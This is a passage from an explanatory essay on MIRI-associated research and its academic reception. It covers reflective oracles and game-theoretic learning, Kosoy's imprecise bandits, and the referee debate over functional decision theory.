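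Their agents consult an oracle instead. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the oracle. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
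- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule prevents contradictions. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because M would always output 0. Always answering no would also be wrong, because M would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule allows random answers in that case.

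The same rule settles matching pennies. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins $1 if the coins match, and Bob wins $1 if they differ. If both were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always want to switch.

Let a be the probability that Ann's program shows heads, and b the probability that Bob's does. Heads earns Ann b dollars on average, and tails earns her 1 − b. Her program uses a test program that outputs 1 with probability

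(b − (1 − b) + 1) / 2 = b.

It queries the oracle about whether this probability is above 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is yes. Bob's program does the same. Heads earns him 1 − a and tails earns him a, so his test program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

1. Suppose b is above 1/2. Ann's program gets a yes and always shows heads, so a = 1. Bob's test program then never outputs 1, so he always shows tails and b = 0, a contradiction.
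2. Suppose b is below 1/2. Ann's program always shows tails, so a = 0. Bob's test program then always outputs 1, so b = 1, another contradiction.
3. So b must be exactly 1/2. If a were anything other than 1/2, Bob's program would get a definite answer and b would be 0 or 1. So a is 1/2 as well.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Each test program can run the other player's program without looping forever, because that program calls the oracle once and stops. The players' programs don't generate any randomness themselves, so all the randomness in their choices comes from the oracle.

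Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists, using a generalization of the fixed-point theorem used in logical induction. They also proved that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

The second result exposes a limitation of the theory, which does not explain how agents come to share an oracle. Suppose two drivers must each choose the left or the right side of the road, and do well only if they choose the same side. Both choose the left under one reflective oracle and the right under another, and they coordinate because they consult the same oracle.

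### Adding a theory of learning

The first paper reached an academic audience at LORI, a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction, and took up five pages of the proceedings. The general proof that a reflective oracle exists is in an appendix to the longer version, which MIRI issued as a technical report. Christiano was affiliated with UC Berkeley, so the project had a university co-author from the start.

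The LORI paper dealt with a single round of play, and its agents did not learn. In a second 2015 paper, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extended the idea to sequences of decisions. They stated without proof that an agent with a reflective oracle could compute its best strategy. Jan Leike, then at the Australian National University, proved this with Taylor and Fallenstein in 2016.

Leike and colleagues built on Hutter's idealized agent AIXI, which considers every computable environment, weighs each by its probability and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is not itself computable, so it does not consider environments that contain another AIXI agent. They therefore replaced the computable environments with those that a randomizing program can compute using a reflective oracle.

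A weighted average of all the environments in the new set is also in the set, as the problem requires, provided the oracle fills in the missing probabilities for programs that never finish. An agent can also use the oracle to find its best action by comparing expected rewards, much as Ann's program does in matching pennies. Environments containing agents with beliefs about the set are therefore in the set themselves, and each agent can give the truth about the others a positive probability.

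A program can also approximate one such oracle. It guesses answers to the first k questions, choosing each probability from a grid with steps of 2^−k, and runs the programs in those questions for k steps to look for contradictions. If it finds none, it moves on to k + 1. If it cannot continue, it goes back and changes an earlier guess. Each answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when. An outside reviewer had found a very similar weakness in MIRI's asymptotic results that year.

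Even a grain of truth is not enough if the players do not know which game they are in. In an example from the 2016 paper, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either could do better by changing strategy, but each believes that any departure from its routine will probably bring zero reward forever, so they never experiment and never discover that they are wrong.

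Leike and colleagues solved this with Thompson sampling, a standard method. An agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agents try enough different actions to learn. For any ε > 0, the probability that an agent could gain more than ε by changing strategy tends to zero.

The learning framework draws heavily on Leike's university research. He and Hutter had published the result behind the example, and they had published the result on Thompson sampling with two other researchers. Leike wrote or co-wrote five of the paper's 20 references. The paper also includes a table translating reinforcement learning terms into game theory terms, and it leaves the proofs about several agents to his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). MIRI's researchers contributed the oracle.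 The collaboration applied it to a problem that academics already wanted to solve, which may be why Soares thought this paper more likely to get a good review than any that Open Philanthropy examined.

### The correction in 2025

The 2016 paper did not fully solve the problem in its title. It concentrated on players who do not know the game, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players do. For players who know the game, Leike and colleagues wrote that the 1993 theorem "immediately implies" convergence. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the set of strategies the theorem needs. The 2016 paper also wrongly required players to know that the others were Bayesian.

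Leike and Taylor co-wrote the correction with Hutter, who is acknowledged in the 2016 paper for his comments and was now a co-author. The main theorem about unknown games survives, but the 2016 paper had been accepted at a conference without proving everything it claimed.

Wyeth and colleagues construct the missing set of strategies and show that Bayesian players who know the game come close to equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player can always do as well with a deterministic strategy and has a reason to randomize only when two options look exactly equally good.

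In the new paper, Wyeth and colleagues also explain how their result avoids two older impossibility theorems. One of these, by John Nachbar, assumes that every randomized strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, whose moves the randomized strategy always makes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy with no such counterpart. In round t, it asks the oracle what the t-th program on a list would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic program is somewhere on the list, so the strategy eventually departs from each one.

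Dean Foster and Peyton Young had raised a different difficulty. If someone adds a small random amount to each payoff, two options almost never have exactly the same value. The players then have no reason to randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable, so it cannot accommodate payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs by filling in probabilities for programs that never finish, so it can make two options exactly equal. This answers Foster and Young's theorem, but the equilibrium is very fragile because it depends on the oracle maintaining that equality.

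They acknowledge that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They also apply the theory to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Earlier work on Self-AIXI had assumed that the agent's strategy was among those it considered, without providing a set of strategies for which this was true. Reflective oracles provide one, and it is easier to see why a single agent would use the same oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

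Reflective oracles have therefore attracted sustained interest outside MIRI. The 2025 paper's four authors list the University of Waterloo; Google DeepMind and the Australian National University; Anthropic; and Median Group (Taylor's affiliation). None lists MIRI, but two had worked on the 2016 paper, and the work was partly supported by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism organization EA Funds. The paper is better evidence of a lasting collaboration than of wide adoption by game theorists.

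### Hypotheses that leave something open

Reflective oracles provide a grain of truth by enlarging the set of hypotheses. A real learner can enlarge its set only so far, because the world is more complicated than any complete description it could use. Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis specifies a set of probability distributions, and the learner judges an action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

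Isaac Levi had already called these sets "credal sets", and Peter Walley had built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. Kosoy (2024) introduces them in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour less when the ball comes from the second urn. A single probability for the second urn cannot explain this, because the values of the red and black bets would have to add up to $100, so they could not both be below $50. But if a person considers any chance of red between 40% and 60% possible, and values each bet by its worst case, then either bet is worth $40 on the second urn and $50 on the first.

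Kosoy's thesis applies this rule to bandits, a standard problem in learning theory named after slot machines. In each round, an agent chooses one of several "arms" and receives a reward, and it has to learn which arms are good as it plays. In Kosoy's version, the true hypothesis gives every arm a credal set. After the agent chooses, an adversary can draw the outcome from any distribution in that arm's set, and the distribution can change from round to round. The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis does not describe.

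One of her examples is a city that resets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average total number of trips is stable but unknown. The split between the two is unpredictable because it depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. The agent can learn the average total, but it has to prepare for any split.

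Suppose one setting of the lights makes beach drivers wait 10 seconds and cinema drivers 50, while another makes everyone wait 30. The second has the better worst case. If everybody then goes to the beach, the first setting would have been much better, but Kosoy does not count this against the agent. Let V be the highest average reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis. Her measure of regret after N rounds is

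N × V − (the agent's expected total reward against the worst permitted adversary).

An agent can therefore have no regret and still miss large gains that the adversary happened to offer. Kosoy calls this a weaker notion of regret and presents it as a tradeoff for assuming less about the world.

### From a general theory to bounds for bandits

The forum sequence was about learning and decision-making in general. The thesis covers only problems in which each round starts afresh, and Kosoy hopes later work will extend it to reinforcement learning, where an action can have lasting effects. Kosoy does not mention infra-Bayesianism or the risks of AI in the abstract. Readers who know imprecise probability or bandits would recognize most of its vocabulary.

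In return for this narrower scope, Kosoy obtained bounds that apply after a finite number of rounds. Her main theorem bounds the regret after N rounds by √N, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the regret were exactly √N, it would be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average shortfall per round would drop from 0.01 to 0.001. The guarantees for logical inductors and BRIAs do not include such a calculation. The constants in Kosoy's bound depend on the problem. She proves lower bounds for some special cases to show which parameters any such result must include.

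She uses the same terms to describe the existing results, so a specialist can see what the new setting adds.

| Setting | What can change from round to round | What the agent's reward is compared with | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit, finitely many arms | Nothing except chance | The best arm | √N |
| Linear bandit | The shape of each arm's reward distribution, but not its average | The best arm | √N, apart from logarithms |
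| Adversarial linear bandit | The rewards, as long as they are a linear function of the arm | The best fixed arm in hindsight | √N, apart from logarithms |
| Kosoy's linear setting | The distribution, within the chosen arm's credal set | The best worst-case guarantee | √N, apart from logarithms |

Her algorithm also comes from an established family called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In the ordinary version, the agent adds a bonus of 2√(ln N / t) to the average reward of an arm it has tried t times. Suppose N is 10,000. An arm that averaged 0.3 over 900 tries scores about 0.50, while one that averaged 0.1 over 100 tries scores about 0.71. The agent picks the second arm, which gets a larger bonus because it has been tried less. Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband had adapted the method to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their agent is optimistic about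 the unknown payoffs but expects its opponent to make the worst possible reply.

Kosoy shows that their games are a special case of her setting. When there is a clear gap between the best choice and the rest, her regret can grow only like ln N, which is about 14 when N is a million, compared with 1,000 for √N. Another algorithm for learning games has regret that grows faster, like N^(2/3), but it covers games that carry over from one step to the next, so she calls the two results incomparable.

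The theorem requires the credal sets to follow from exact linear equations about average outcomes. "The average number of trips is 0.6" is acceptable, but "the average is at least 0.6" is not. The urn whose chance of red lies between 40% and 60% is also excluded, if taken directly. Kosoy says the only motivation for this restriction is that it makes an upper bound much easier to derive, and that some simple problems without it have strong negative results. The infra-Bayesian idea of leaving parts of the world open therefore applies to many more cases than those in which the thesis proves that an agent can learn quickly.

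Her adviser was Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a well-known learning theorist. The thesis has the features that outside reviewers had found lacking in MIRI's 2016 paper on delayed feedback, especially a thorough account of earlier results and an explanation of why the standard methods do not apply. This fits the view that supervision would help MIRI's theorists. But a thesis normally requires a background chapter, and Kosoy had had eight more years to learn the field, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to Shalev-Shwartz.

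### Later papers on robust learning

Two later papers continue the research under the name "robust" learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) adapts an existing measure of difficulty, the decision-estimation coefficient, to hypotheses that assign a set of distributions to each action. Roughly, the coefficient measures how much reward an agent may have to lose in a round when the rival models are too similar to distinguish by the outcome. One earlier version excludes any model that differs from the agent's current estimate by more than a fixed limit. The paper's "fuzzy" version softens this cutoff, so half of the regret from a model at twice the limit, measured by squared distance, can still count.

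Kosoy had noted that somebody should also study how much computation such learning requires, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up that question. It also relates robust bandits to learning with hypotheses that may answer "don't know" for some cases, and to smoothed online learning, in which an adversary must choose from a limited set of distributions. That set is a credal set, which the learner knows in advance in smoothed online learning but has to discover in a robust bandit. However, smoothed online learning compares the learner with the best hypothesis in hindsight, and the paper acknowledges that the worst-case value used for robust bandits is an easier target.

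These comparisons give learning theorists a familiar starting point, but independent responses from them are hard to find. Both papers develop the framework rather than use it to answer a question from outside it, so they are better evidence that the research has continued than that outsiders have adopted it. Shalev-Shwartz's supervision is the clearest sign of interest from an established learning theorist, although supervising a thesis is not the same as building on its results.

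## Functional decision theory and its academic referees

Philosophers had argued about rational choice for decades before MIRI did, so many of them were qualified to criticize functional decision theory (FDT). According to FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. MIRI's researchers set out the theory in two papers in 2017. Nate Soares wrote one with the philosopher Ben Levinstein, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020. He wrote the other with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a philosophy journal rejected it. One of that journal's referees, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, then made his reasons public.

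### Death in Damascus

In a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to meet him. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) turns the story into a decision problem. Death has already predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000, and you lose it if Death is in the same city. Soares and Levinstein made Death a perfect predictor, but they thought a nearly perfect one would change little. Suppose he is right 99% of the time.

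Causal decision theory (CDT) compares the effects of the available actions. Death has already made his prediction, so nothing you do now can affect where he goes. If you expect to stay, you should think there is a 99% chance that he is in Damascus. Staying is then worth 1% of $1,000, or $10, while fleeing is worth $990 minus the $1 cost. But if you therefore decide to flee, you should expect Death to be in Aleppo, and staying looks better.

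| What you expect to do | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | What CDT favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $10 | $989 | Fleeing |
| Flee | $990 | $9 | Staying |

James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, lets the agent keep revising its expectations until the two options look equally good. In this example, that happens when the agent is about 50.05% confident that it will stay. Each option then seems worth about $500, although the agent knows it has only a 1% chance of surviving.

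Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. Whether you learn that you will stay or that you will flee, your chance of survival is 1%, which is worth $10. Fleeing also costs $1, which reduces its value to $9, so EDT recommends staying.

An FDT agent makes the same comparison, 10 against 9, for a different reason. Death's prediction depends on what your decision procedure outputs. If the procedure had output "flee", Death would probably have predicted that and gone to Aleppo. An FDT agent imagines Death's location changing along with its own choice, even though the choice doesn't cause the change. The same reasoning favours cooperation between two copies of a program in the prisoner's dilemma, which Critch's programs achieve by finding a proof.

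All three theories add up the value of each possible outcome of an action, weighted by a probability. They differ in which probability they use for a state of the world s when the agent considers an action a:

- EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of s given that the agent does a.
- CDT uses P(s | do(action = a)).
- FDT uses P(s | do(output of the procedure = a)).

The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting one variable and recalculating only what depends on it. CDT counts only causal dependence, while FDT also counts logical dependence, such as the link between two calculators working out the same sum.

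FDT and EDT recommend different actions in a blackmail case. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it is true, then sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. Once you have the letter, paying is evidence that you have no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying has no effect on whether you have termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average and people who would refuse lose $10,000. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

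Soares and Levinstein also had to show that CDT fails in cases where philosophers might agree on the right answer. They borrowed one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which fleeing is free and you can buy, for $1, a coin whose fall even a perfect predictor cannot foresee. Buying the coin raises your chance of survival from zero to one half. But in their journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the causal agent declines because it values the coin at $499 and at least one of the cities at $500 or more. In a note, they allow that an agent following some other version of CDT might buy the coin.

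They therefore invented a harder case for CDT. You can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If you die there, you can talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. After the cost of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

| Your choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
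| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, either city is better than Olympus, so standard versions of CDT rule out the climb. But Death will be wherever you go, so a causal agent dies in a city and gets nothing, while an FDT agent climbs and gets $500. Levinstein and Soares knew of only one possible exception among versions of CDT, an unusual one by Wolfgang Spohn.

### Two papers with different fates

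Soares and Levinstein presented their paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and the article appeared in May 2020, with Levinstein's name first. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a preprint posted in October 2017, gave a fuller account of the theory.

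In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz reported that he had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for an unnamed philosophy journal. He had recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. It is unclear whether another journal has published it since. Schwarz still cited it as a preprint in a 2022 blog post.

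| | *Cheating Death in Damascus* | *Functional Decision Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Levinstein, a university philosopher, and Soares | Yudkowsky and Soares, both at MIRI |
| Length | 30 journal pages | More than 30 preprint pages |
| Main cases | Mostly problems in which CDT gives unstable advice | Nine problems, including some where the agent can already see the outcome |
| Rival theories | Discusses how Joyce and Frank Arntzenius extend CDT to unstable cases | Uses Pearl's version of CDT, with a shorter discussion of Joyce and Arntzenius |
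| Main claim | FDT solves counterexamples to both CDT and EDT | FDT appears superior in every "fair" problem |

The two papers are similar in length, and both admit that FDT is incomplete. They differ mainly in how much controversy they take on. Levinstein and Soares rely on cases they think have fairly clear answers. They discuss Newcomb's problem, the best-known dispute in the field, but say it cannot decide between the theories because intuitions about it are so divided.

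In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the closed box only if she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since the contents are already fixed, while EDT and FDT recommend taking only the closed one. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a version with two transparent boxes, where FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000 even when you can see the million. Levinstein and Soares's manuscript omits this version.

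MIRI was less restrained when it publicized the work, claiming in *New paper* (2017) that FDT outperformed all earlier theories in every case that Soares and Levinstein considered. This is wrong, because EDT also stays in Damascus and CDT also refuses the termite letter. Soares and Levinstein argue instead that neither rival gets all the cases right.

Levinstein and Soares revised their paper between the workshop and the journal. In 2017 they had argued that a causal agent in Damascus should toss a mental coin weighted to match its beliefs, though they acknowledged that Joyce did not require this. In the later manuscript, they instead make the coin one of the agent's options and add that a causal agent without a coin may still pay to flee. They also changed the diagram of the termite case to include the agent's disposition to pay, and added a general formula for agents who are unsure which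 diagram describes their situation.

Both the workshop paper and the manuscript call the counterexamples to CDT and EDT "fatal" in the abstract. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) calls them only "counterexamples" in its published abstract. Referees often ask for such changes, but the editors, other philosophers or the authors themselves could have prompted this one. The theory and its main cases stayed the same.

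### Schwarz's objections to the exposition

Schwarz thought FDT was wrong, but he did not recommend against publication for that reason. He wrote that he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers. In his view, a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares's paper made a significant point but did not meet the other three standards.

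Schwarz's main complaint about clarity was that Yudkowsky and Soares described FDT in two incompatible ways. In some passages the agent considers what would happen if it took an action, and in others it considers what would happen if FDT recommended that action. Suppose you are facing an empty transparent box. If you took it, you would ordinarily expect to get nothing. But if FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and filled it. Schwarz advised them to use only the second description and to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently. This would have made the theory clearer without changing any of its recommendations.

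He also found the paper's treatment of earlier work inadequate. It did not mention Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" or David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, which make similar proposals for similar cases. The 2017 preprint does cite a later article by Gauthier, along with Spohn and others, so Yudkowsky and Soares did not present every idea as new. Schwarz also thought they had ignored most detailed formulations of CDT and criticized both rival theories with objections their defenders had already answered. For example, many causal theorists do not accept that CDT goes wrong in Ahmed's coin case.

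The preprint also has arithmetic slips that a referee could easily have corrected. In one passage, Yudkowsky and Soares value a 99% chance of $1,000,000 at $999,000, though they give the correct figure of $990,000 elsewhere. In another, they have an FDT agent pay a blackmailer $1,000 to avoid a 0.011% chance of losing $1,000,000. The expected loss is only $110, so the agent should refuse. They probably meant 0.11%.

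Readers on LessWrong disputed Schwarz's essay, and one argued in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* that some of his criticisms were unfair and others simply wrong. Schwarz himself believed that the paper could probably have been published after several more rounds of major revisions, and he noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He also denied that the editors had rejected the paper because the authors were outsiders. This is only one referee's view, but it suggests that a co-author who knew the field could have helped. Levinstein may have helped with the other paper in this way.

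### What depends on a decision procedure?

FDT faces the problem of counterfactuals from MIRI's 2014 agenda. The decision procedure is a mathematical function, so imagining that it gave a different output is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted they had no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and called this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT.

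Schwarz pointed out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, an agent that supposes it recommends two can derive both that the closed box is empty and that the closed box contains a million dollars. An agent that remained certain of basic arithmetic while making this supposition would also break the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximizing expected value from simpler conditions on preferences, applies to FDT, but the theorem requires probabilities that obey those laws.

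Yudkowsky and Soares considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They argued that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may well be true. But mathematicians do not know whether it is true, whereas an FDT agent may be almost certain what its own procedure outputs. Logical induction does not solve this problem either, and the later theory of bounded inductive rationality avoids it.

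The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He observed that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and nothing about your decision procedure. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thought that most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem would be like this, although one of FDT's supposed attractions was that it recommends taking one box.

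Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this result. Levinstein and Soares do accept it in a similar case, saying that an FDT agent should take both boxes if the predictor looks only at people's eye colour. This answer is consistent, but MacAskill replied that the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction.

He also doubted that there is any objective fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer that an ordinary one shows as positive, and leave the sign off every negative answer. It computes something different if its users read the sign in the usual way, but does the same sums in a different notation if they read a minus sign as meaning "positive". Whether FDT recommends one box or two could therefore depend on how someone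 chooses to interpret the predictor's machinery. And if someone gradually changed a simple physical process into a sophisticated predictor, FDT's advice would have to switch at some arbitrary point.

Levinstein and Soares left these questions open too. They wrote that FDT needs a worked-out theory of logically impossible suppositions, or a formulation that avoids them, and an account of when two procedures are similar enough. They argued that FDT's recommendations were clear in the cases they discussed. The *Journal of Philosophy* published their paper anyway, so these gaps alone do not explain why another journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

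### Recommendations that seem bad for the agent

Other objections would apply even if somebody filled that gap. Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who is very good at predicting whether people will pay. You can avoid ruin by paying him $1. Nobody will ever blackmail you again, so refusing cannot protect you in future. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

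MacAskill's example is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. She has since died, you are the last person in the universe, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT still recommends the left box. If your procedure output "left", she would almost certainly have predicted this and not planted the bomb, and you would save $100. On this reasoning, you should take the right box only if your life is worth more than $100 × 10^24.

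MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should accept a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you know exactly what each action will bring you, you should take the one that brings you the most. FDT violates it, while CDT and EDT recommend the right-hand box.

Yudkowsky and Soares had defended similar choices in their preprint. In their blackmail case, once the blackmailer has made her threat, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. If there is only a 0.09% chance that she mistakenly threatens a person who would refuse, being someone who refuses costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000. They argued that an agent told about the situation in advance would commit to refusing, and that a rational agent should not need the commitment. But this shows only that it is good to be an agent who refuses, and a causal theorist can accept that and still think it rational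 to pay once the threat has arrived.

A LessWrong reader defended FDT on different grounds, arguing that you cannot tell whether you are the real victim or a hypothetical one in the blackmailer's prediction, so you should choose with both possibilities in mind. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Another reader objected that with a perfect predictor an FDT agent could never receive the threat at all. Schwarz answered that he had assumed very reliable predictors, not perfect ones, so an FDT agent could still receive the threat.

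Schwarz admitted that neither side could prove its judgment about blackmail from neutral premises. Another round of refereeing could have made Yudkowsky and Soares's case clearer, but it would probably not have resolved this disagreement. Levinstein and Soares largely avoided it by leaving out cases in which an agent following FDT knowingly accepts a worse outcome, so their paper's acceptance does not show that referees approved of FDT's recommendations in those cases.

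### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. Schwarz replied that this depends on which agents one compares. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do better, but those who would refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. An engineer designing an agent might care more about lifetime results, but FDT agents could still do worse by that measure if someone went around punishing them.

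Yudkowsky and Soares agreed that no theory wins in every environment, so they limited their claim to "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They had no formal definition of fairness and explained why one was hard to find. For example, if someone punishes anybody who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though it is punished for what it does and not for the theory it follows. In the version that Schwarz refereed, they claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems and often better, which is more cautious than the claim in the preprint. He still objected that a causal theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

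Schwarz used another example to argue that FDT can make its followers' lives worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. Someone who followed causal decision theory would not have children and would be happier. Even this example did not produce agreement, since one commenter on the LessWrong reply to Schwarz accepted that having children was the winning choice.

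Levinstein and Soares take up a similar question in a case from Joyce. You are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A brain lesion that makes people bolder but spoils their aim affects 20% of people. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which is worth −30. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit, which is worth 10. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17, while people who do nothing get 0.

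Levinstein and Soares argue that the lesion must influence people by bypassing their decision procedure, since it cannot change the output of a mathematical function. If the details are filled in one way, the procedure should use the original 20% chance of a lesion whenever it is in control. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it. They concede that agents who shoot may do worse on average, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. The reply is reasonable, but it means that average results cannot show which theory is best until one decides which influences on them to ignore.

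MacAskill made the ambiguity explicit. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT gets more utility, they move between judging individual acts, lasting dispositions and procedures for making decisions. Following FDT might be a good policy even if some acts it recommends are irrational. In a later forum post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, another critic insists that decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A reader of the LessWrong copy called this "tendentious", because it assumes the point that FDT's defenders dispute.

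Schwarz also thought an engineer could get many of FDT's benefits from CDT by changing what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish causal agent confesses. If she cares about her clone as much as herself, she minimizes their total sentence, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so staying silent is never worse than confessing. An agent too proud to give in to threats would also refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought this situation almost never arises in practice.

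FDT has since appeared in academic work as an alternative to CDT and EDT. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), published in a refereed philosophy journal, mentions it alongside "cohesive decision theory" as a theory that agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem. But Levinstein had also co-written the earlier paper on FDT, so the mention is weak evidence of wider acceptance. The reader who defended FDT against the forum post claimed that many accomplished philosophers now work outside universities, at AI companies and research organizations, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. If so, the theory would have more support than academic journals suggest, but the claim is difficult to check.
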